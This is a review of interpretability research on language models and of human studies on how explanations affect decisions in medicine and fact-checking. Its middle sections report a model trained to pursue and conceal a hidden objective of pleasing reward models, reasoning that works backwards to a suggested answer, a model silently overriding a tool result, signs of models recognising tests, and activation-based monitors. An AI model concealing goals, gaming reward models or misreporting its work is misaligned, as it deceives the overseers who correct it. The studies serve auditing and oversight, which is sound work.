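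SAIA also did worse when the planted weakness went against expectations, such as an apron detector that preferred men. Li and colleagues suggest that assumptions in the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, affect the search. An automated agent may therefore overlook the same unlikely shortcuts as a person. Current language models and image generators are much better than those used in MAIA and SAIA, which should make failed edits and careless conclusions less common. Researchers still use the approach. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA agent names visual concepts in up to 25 rounds of experiments.

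SAIA tested widely used models and found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists partly by traditional laboratories. It also found that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk is still a pedestrian, so a lower score there is a fault that could affect safety. But a photograph of a teacher in a park may contain nothing that identifies the person as a teacher, in which case using the classroom is reasonable. SAIA's experiments can show that a model relies on a feature, but people have to judge whether that reliance is appropriate.

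## What have several views revealed about large language models?

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. An *internal feature* is a unit or pattern in these activations that responds to something in the text, such as a date or a mention of Texas. People usually explain a feature with a short text label, which they write after reading passages that strongly activate it. MAIA described neurons in image models in a similar way. Such a label is a model hypothesis because it predicts which other passages will activate the feature.

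### One neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily such a label can be wrong. They used a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the result depended on where the sentences came from.

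| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common | Label it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means | Song titles |
| Wikipedia | They begin with a date, such as 15 September 1940 | Historical events |
| Novels | A character takes an object out of a pocket or briefcase | Small physical actions |

Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets chosen at random. They also found one in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a random direction, which is a sum of all the neurons with random weights. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of meaning, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces one about as often.

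Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues report annotating 25 neurons, but 25 is the sum of their counts for the four datasets, so they probably annotated 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences that most activate a neuron come from different regions in each dataset. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten sentences often resemble one another regardless of what the neuron encodes. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 in 25.

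Some meanings held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. The word's five frequencies can fall in 5! = 120 orders, two of which are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady change 1.7% of the time. Within single datasets, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs changed steadily. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once. Most of these patterns were therefore specific to particular datasets.

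Adding datasets showed that the label "song titles" was wrong for neuron 221 but didn't produce a better one, and there may be no short label that fits. Neurons in newer models may be easier to label. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which reports that most neurons it examined have a single function.

### Building a graph for one prompt

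Because one neuron often does several unrelated things, researchers at the AI company Anthropic replace the neurons with units that are easier to label. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The method works in four steps:

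1. **Train a replacement for the neurons.** At each layer l, the replacement reads the model's activations xₗ and computes its own features aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ), where JumpReLU sets small values to zero. It then approximates the output of that layer's neurons as ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, a sum over all layers k up to l. E and D are weights. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises having many features active at once.
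2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers add whatever the approximation missed and copy the original attention patterns. On this prompt, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model.
3. **Draw the graph.** Each active feature is a node. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection.
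4. **Prune it.** Removing weak nodes and arrows typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which account for about 80% of what the full graph explained.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to that feature's input. If another feature contributes −0.1, the total input is 0.7, and the "Texas" feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. Mapping these contributions produces an *attribution graph*, a local explanation that, unlike a heatmap, shows the steps between the input and the output.

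To label a feature, researchers read texts that activate it to different degrees, check which output words it promotes, and look at its neighbours in the graph. They then group features with related roles by hand. Example texts can mislead researchers, as they did with BERT. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for features involved in adding two-digit numbers by running all 10,000 possible problems, and found numerous mistakes. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", which would include 7 + 8, but the feature was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

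Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy ones where it was at least 80% confident. The corrections make the outputs match, but they don't guarantee that the replacement produces them in the same way as the original. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers still have to test on the original model.

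### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In one case, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

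The attribution graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" by both a two-step path and a direct one. The two-step path led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The direct path ran from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path by changing features in the original model.

| Change to the model's features | How the model completed the sentence |
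|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last result is strong evidence for the two-step path, because a clumsy change could easily have stopped the model from answering "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it answer with the capital of California. The third row counts against the possibility that the "California" features make "Sacramento" more likely in any sentence, since the "Texas" features did not lead to "Austin" once the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

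The tests give less evidence of how much each path normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to negative values rather than just switching them off, and Ameisen and colleagues explain that they usually chose the layers where a change had the largest effect. Across many pairs of features, a graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing a feature. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

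Graphs also showed that the model can plan a rhyme before writing the line, though the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme on reaching the end. Asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model lacks the right features.

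These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Many failures involve attention, which the method copies from the model without explaining. When the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

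### Why one graph does not explain the whole model

It is hard to turn an explanation of one prompt into a global explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An apparent "say 'during'" feature on one prompt was one of several, each for different contexts.

The replacement does have connections that are the same for every prompt, so one could try to read the global mechanism from those. But with millions of features, many strong connections link features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection Vᵢⱼ by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

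Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activities and E is the average over many texts. If the features never occur together, the result is zero. The filter makes many connections easier to interpret, but it can also remove important ones. If feature i always prevents feature j from becoming active, the two never occur together, and the connection that keeps j inactive disappears from the global account. As with a flat partial dependence plot, the average hides an effect that matters.

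The approach worked better for a single kind of task. Most connections made sense among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, and some of these features had wider uses. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature helped to explain a prediction that does not look like arithmetic. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998.

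### Is the model's own explanation true?

A language model can also describe its reasoning in words. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one path calculating that the sum ends in 5 and another estimating that it is near 92, which together gave 95. The model does add the final digits, as it said, but the graph shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add by a separate process.

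The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be unfaithful. In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. When the prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The true value is about 0.76 (in radians), so the error is easy to miss. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

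Lindsey and colleagues then varied the suggestion, and the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the answer the prompt suggested. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 every time. This test requires no access to the model's internals, and it is enough to show that the suggestion determines the answer. The graph also shows how this happens. However, the researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and detecting unfaithful reasoning that nobody suspects would be harder.

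Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and teams with different kinds of access tried to discover it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, which are models that score another model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that it attributed to all reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to satisfy 47 of these preferences and to conceal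 why.

The model's behaviour revealed odd habits but not the reason for them. Chocolate in a soup recipe and advice to vote after a political question could look like unrelated faults. The five preferences left out of the second stage provide better evidence of the reason. One was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model added such verses about 85% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. This suggests that it had learned to satisfy reward models in general.

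Lindsey and colleagues found internal features that connected the habits, including one for the reward-model preferences described in the invented study. This feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format and kept the same text. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones.

| Habit in one example | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
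|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 in an answer about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote, in the same answer | 56% | 0% |

The chocolate habit was different because, although suppressing the features changed the model's favourite soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, the graph showed that ordinary cooking features contributed most to the choice of chocolate. The second stage of training had apparently created a separate habit alongside the general objective, so the objective of pleasing reward models does not fully explain the model's behaviour.

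The training data contained the most direct evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to AI agents with different tools. Agents succeeded if they established that the model's habits came from knowledge of reward models' documented preferences. Those that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from both stages did worse because they looked mainly at the second stage, where they expected to find the cause.

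A sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool that splits activations into features, did not reliably help. It revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with this tool only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. The tool may therefore have helped partly by letting agents search the training data indirectly.

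Agents did better with a new tool that translates activations into sentences. With it, they could discover the objective without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The tool also helped agents that had the data from both stages, but not those that had only the first-stage data and could find the documents by searching. The translations helped explain habits that agents had already seen, but did not help them find significantly more.

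This test somewhat favoured the new tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found the reward-model feature. At a later layer, the translations mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed an existing grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This change is reasonable because such evidence can reveal the objective, but it makes the comparison with earlier audits less direct.

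### Translating activity into sentences

The tool is called a natural language autoencoder, and it consists of two copies of the language model. The first receives an activation, a list of numbers h, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

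where R(z) is the reconstruction. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no correct description to compare z with. Reconstruction provides an indirect check, because a description that leaves out important information should make the numbers harder to recover.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

1 − L / (error from always guessing the average activation).

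If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the description reduces it to 0.3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of ordinary text, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The sentences could score well without being true, because the two copies could develop a private code in which, say, the order of the paragraphs carries information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, reworded them or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

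They also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the output. In a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break in the carrot poem mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. Still, attribution graphs and translated activations both indicate that Claude models plan rhymes, although the evidence comes from two different models.

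Adding "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name any number to write. The behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

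### Checking the sentences against other evidence

The descriptions are most useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and found such examples in the data.

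In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool ran and outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but the graph is evidence only of where the number came from.

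Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make a substantial number of false claims about the input text, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. Removing a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging individual claims.

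These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is planning or has inferred are more interesting and harder to verify. The first copy is a language model, so it may add a plausible inference that the activation does not contain.

To test one such claim, the researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any description indicated this. On 10 of 16 standard tests, more than 5% of conversations counted, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations counted, both about designing tests. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic generally lowered the figures, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real. Yet in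 a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, it mentioned being tested in its written reasoning more often than the descriptions indicated, because 50 random tokens can easily miss the relevant passage.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. It learns from examples with known answers. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10%, and the oracles also made confident false statements. Because a question can suggest its own answer, an oracle asked whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian can produce a plausible "yes" without using the activation. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is therefore better evidence.

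### Use in monitoring

Anthropic now runs monitors based on translating activations into text, according to Lindsey's update of December 2026. Lindsey also reports that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Lindsey considers the translation tools promising but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

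A fairly accurate monitor can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 involves hidden misconduct by the model, and that a monitor flags 80% of these and 4% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 80 of the 100 real cases and 3,996 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the model's actions, its training data or an intervention, to find the real cases among the alarms, and they would still miss the 20 it didn't flag.

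## Do people decide better when text and images are combined?

A doctor who gets advice from an AI system has to decide whether to accept it, often within a minute. An explanation helps if it makes the doctor more likely to accept right advice or reject wrong advice. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether a sentence, a saliency map or both helped people do this when reading chest X-rays.

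### An experiment with chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a saliency map, advice with a sentence, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. They completed the conditions in random order, and the best-performing 20% earned double pay.

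A single network produced all the advice, although participants believed that each condition used a different AI system. The network's image encoder turns an X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid of features and uses them to predict findings. A text generator then uses the grid and the predicted finding to write a sentence about the evidence. It learned from sentences in real radiology reports, which describe details such as a finding's location and size and how certain the radiologist was. The saliency maps come from Grad-CAM, applied to the same image encoder.

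The text generator receives the prediction, as in Park and colleagues' system for questions about photographs, so its sentence may cite evidence that the classifier did not use. Three experienced radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was factually correct, not how faithful it was to the classifier's reasoning. These examples from the study show that good explanations can accompany wrong advice.

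| Suggested finding | Advice | Explanation | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Right | Mostly correct | High accuracy, especially with text |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Wrong | Mostly incorrect | They noticed the error more often |
| Bleeding in the lungs | Wrong | Mostly correct | They agreed with the error more often |
| Aspiration (inhaled material) | Right | Mostly incorrect | They did worse than with no explanation |

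In the first two examples, the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice. In the last two it does not.

### Text caused over-reliance, and a saliency map reduced it

Across all 80 cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues split the cases by whether the advice was correct and how good the explanation was.

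| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text alone against both | −7.3 |
| Wrong advice | Text alone against map alone | −6.2 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text alone against both | +5.7 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text alone against map alone | +6.6 |
| Quality matches advice | Both against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Quality matches advice | Both against text alone | +7.1 |
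| Quality matches advice | Both against map alone | +4.5 |

The results in the first four rows arise because people agreed with the advice more often when it came with text alone (67.3% of the time) than in the other conditions (63.8% on average). Agreeing more often leads to worse decisions when the advice is wrong, and to better ones when correct advice comes with a poor explanation. The harm was greatest when wrong advice came with a good sentence, which made people 10.1 points more likely to agree than with no explanation.

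Adding a saliency map to the text reduced this over-reliance. But Kayser and colleagues do not report that the combination did better than advice alone across all cases where the advice was wrong, so the map may only have offset harm that the text caused.

The gain of 6.3 points over no explanation is the best evidence for combining text and images, but it applies only when the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice. Users cannot know beforehand whether the two match, because they would have to judge both, and anyone who could do that reliably would not need either. When the two did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with saliency maps and by 3.9 points with the combination, though the latter drop was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

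If both figures for the combination are comparisons with no explanation, its average benefit depends on the share of matching cases, p:

6.3p − 3.9(1 − p).

The benefit is zero when p is about 0.38. If half the cases match, it is 1.2 points, which would be hard to detect in a study of this size and might not justify the extra reading time.

Better explanations therefore do not necessarily lead to better decisions. A more capable text generator would probably describe X-rays more accurately even when the suggested finding was wrong, and such descriptions misled participants most. To help users, explanations would have to be noticeably worse, or at least less certain, when the advice is wrong.

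The p-values in the main results are not adjusted for the many comparisons made. The evidence for the 6.3-point gain (p < 0.005) is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 7.3-point difference between text and the combination (p < 0.05).

### Melanoma: more confidence, slightly more accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system whose text and images are more closely connected to its diagnosis. The system looks for established signs, such as thick branched lines, in a photograph of a skin lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. The text names the signs, and the photograph has outlines showing where the system detected them.

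In the first phase of the experiment, clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles without help. In the second they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third they saw both the diagnosis and its explanation. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), repeated the last two phases with other participants and an improved system. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and for moles.

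| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis, text and marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 2025 study, 76 dermatologists | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

In the 2024 study, nearly all the improvement came from the system's diagnosis. Adding the explanation contributed 0.9 points, which was not significant (p = 0.34), but it raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's decisions by 18%. Some of these increases may have come from the system's confidence, which was displayed only in the third phase. When the system was wrong, clinicians' agreement with it rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This rise was not significant either, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study does not rule out a considerable increase in over-reliance.

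The 2025 gain of 2.8 percentage points was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, so the gain amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In a smaller group of 25, whose eye movements the researchers recorded with a dedicated device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but this increase was not statistically significant on its own.

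Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the 2025 study found a larger effect. Participants only had to give a diagnosis, whereas those in 2024 also rated their confidence and trust. The 2025 classifier was more accurate (86.5% against 81%). The new system also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the old one listed every sign it had predicted, including doubtful ones.

In both studies, participants saw the explanations last, on lesions they had already diagnosed. Chanda and colleagues point to evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second attempt can help in other ways, such as through practice. Neither study tested for this with a group that saw the model's diagnosis twice without an explanation. The studies also had no group with only text or only marked regions, so they do not show that combining the two is better than using either alone.

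The 2025 participants may also have improved by following the system more often. In the 753 cases used to compare eye movements, the number in which they agreed with the system's diagnosis rose from 644 to 658. The classifier was more accurate than the average dermatologist, so following it more often would generally raise accuracy. The explanation was also less closely tied to the diagnosis than in 2024, because the new system predicts the diagnosis and the signs through separate outputs instead of determining the diagnosis from the signs.

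Heatmaps without text show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions, and 88.5% accurate with both predictions and heatmaps. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

### Text, charts and speech

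Explanations made a larger difference in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022). In the study, 375 people each rated the credibility of four statements from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 100. An answer was correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

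| What participants received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No advice or explanation | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Adding text or speech to charts made them much more useful, but the combinations were not significantly better than text or speech alone, so the improvement came from the words. The text, which the speech version read aloud, began with the system's verdict, such as "somewhat credible", while the charts showed only percentages and numbers of articles. Adding the verdict as a label above the charts might have removed much of the text's advantage.

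The advice was always correct, so anyone who copied it would have scored 100%. Accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth, as people increasingly agreed with the system. Robbemond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test wrong advice, so the study could not detect over-reliance. They also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation. The comparison with the control group therefore measures the effect of advice and explanation together.

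Trust did not differ significantly between the six groups, although the paper concludes that people trusted the system more when explanations were present. Accuracy did change, whereas the 2024 melanoma study found a change in trust but not in accuracy.

### Do a photograph and a list of facts agree?

A more recent experiment included wrong advice and measured separately how people responded to it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but did not work in the trade. GPT-5.1 judged each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both, giving a short text explanation each time.

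All participants saw the overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with or without explanations. The study therefore combined views of the input rather than forms of explanation, but it raises a similar question about what people conclude when two views agree.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
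|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| All three verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Showing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve accuracy. Explanations improved accuracy, but the result was only just significant (one-sided p = 0.025), and again there was no sign that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. Every group would have done better by always following the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

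People followed the advice more when the separate verdicts agreed, but disagreement did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was equally reliable in both cases, which meant agreement was no evidence that it was right. Outside the experiment, agreement between photographs and specifications may well be such evidence, so participants were not unreasonable to rely on it. It is surprising, however, that conflicting verdicts did not make them more cautious.

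People may treat a sentence and a heatmap the same way when the two agree, even if both come from the same image encoder, as they do in Kayser and colleagues' system.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises another experiment, in which conflict did make people question an AI's decision. Wrong text and wrong images together were doubly misleading, and misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in text. In the X-ray study, by contrast, text caused more over-reliance than saliency maps. This may be because non-specialists find a saliency map over an X-ray hard to interpret, so it persuades them less than a clearer picture would.

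### People prefer combinations, but not always for good reasons

*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023) studied an app that recommends exercises to people with chronic pain. Users describe a recent episode of pain and how they reacted. Someone who was frustrated or scared might get a mindfulness exercise. The visual explanation shows the themes in the user's answers and highlights those that led to the recommendation. The text explains why those themes matter, for example that negative emotions can make pain feel worse.

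Each of the 262 participants saw either a text or a visual explanation, and then the two combined. Of those who saw the visual explanation first, 83.7% did not prefer it alone, and of those who saw the text first, 73.7% did not prefer the text alone. People said that text gave them more insight, while the visual explanation was easier to scan. They rated the combination as more useful than either form, but their ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction did not change significantly.

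Participants always saw the combination second, which may have influenced their ratings. People who enjoy demanding thinking rated the combination slightly lower than the single form for trust, transparency and usefulness, yet most of them still preferred it. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure whether the combination helped people understand the recommendations better or choose more suitable exercises. The app uses rules written by health specialists, so the study concerns how to present reasons and does not test explanations for a trained model.

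The participants in the X-ray study also liked text. The table shows their average ranking of the four conditions, where 1 is best, and the time they took for each X-ray.

| | Average rank | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 |

Participants thought the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Yet when the advice was wrong, they did better with the maps. A hospital that asked its doctors which explanation they preferred would probably choose text, either alone or with a map. Participants ranked these two options almost equally, but text alone led to more over-reliance. They took almost no longer with the combination than with text alone.

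The mismatch can also go the other way. Robbemond and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people preferred graphics but did better with text when judging how long a news article would take to read. Preferences therefore don't reliably show which form works better.

### Why the results differ

The answer depends partly on the task. Anyone can copy a verdict about a news claim, but using a sentence about an X-ray takes some ability to check it against the image. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support.

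Expertise matters too, but the evidence on how is inconsistent. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, examining skin through a magnifying instrument, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used it had the largest fall in accuracy, perhaps because they were less able to check whether the signs were really there. The 2025 study found no such relationship, but it measured experience as years of work as a dermatologist. Someone can work for many years without using dermoscopy often, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

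Some people may barely use the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested highlighting, bar charts and full text, and found that participants often spent very little time on them. A small difference between forms in such a study is weak evidence of how much each could help someone who read it carefully. Kayser and colleagues tried to prevent this inattention by asking participants after every case how useful the explanation had been, which may have made them pay more attention than doctors would in a busy clinic.

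The choice of outcome can also change the conclusion. The 2024 melanoma explanations increased confidence and trust but made little difference to accuracy. More trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system too little. Chanda, Wies and colleagues later reported both a benefit and a harm in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

### Better decisions do not prove better understanding

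For decisions with two options, accuracy depends on three quantities:

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R,

where a is the share of advice that is right, F is the share of right advice that people follow, and R is the share of wrong advice that they reject. In the used-car study, going from the overall verdict alone to all three verdicts with explanations raised F from 67.8% to 77.4% and lowered R from 43.8% to 35.4%. With a = 0.75, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

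If people had behaved the same way but only 40% of the advice had been right, accuracy would have fallen from 53.4% to 52.2%. The original gain came from following good advice more often, which people can do without learning anything about when the model fails. An improvement in both F and R would be stronger evidence that the explanations helped people recognise errors.

Even then, people might have learned about the case rather than the model. A sentence that points out a faint shadow on an X-ray can help a doctor who had overlooked it, whether or not the classifier used the shadow. Researchers could test this by showing some participants the same sentence as a colleague's note, with no mention of AI. If the note helped them just as much, the benefit would come from information about the X-ray rather than about the model.

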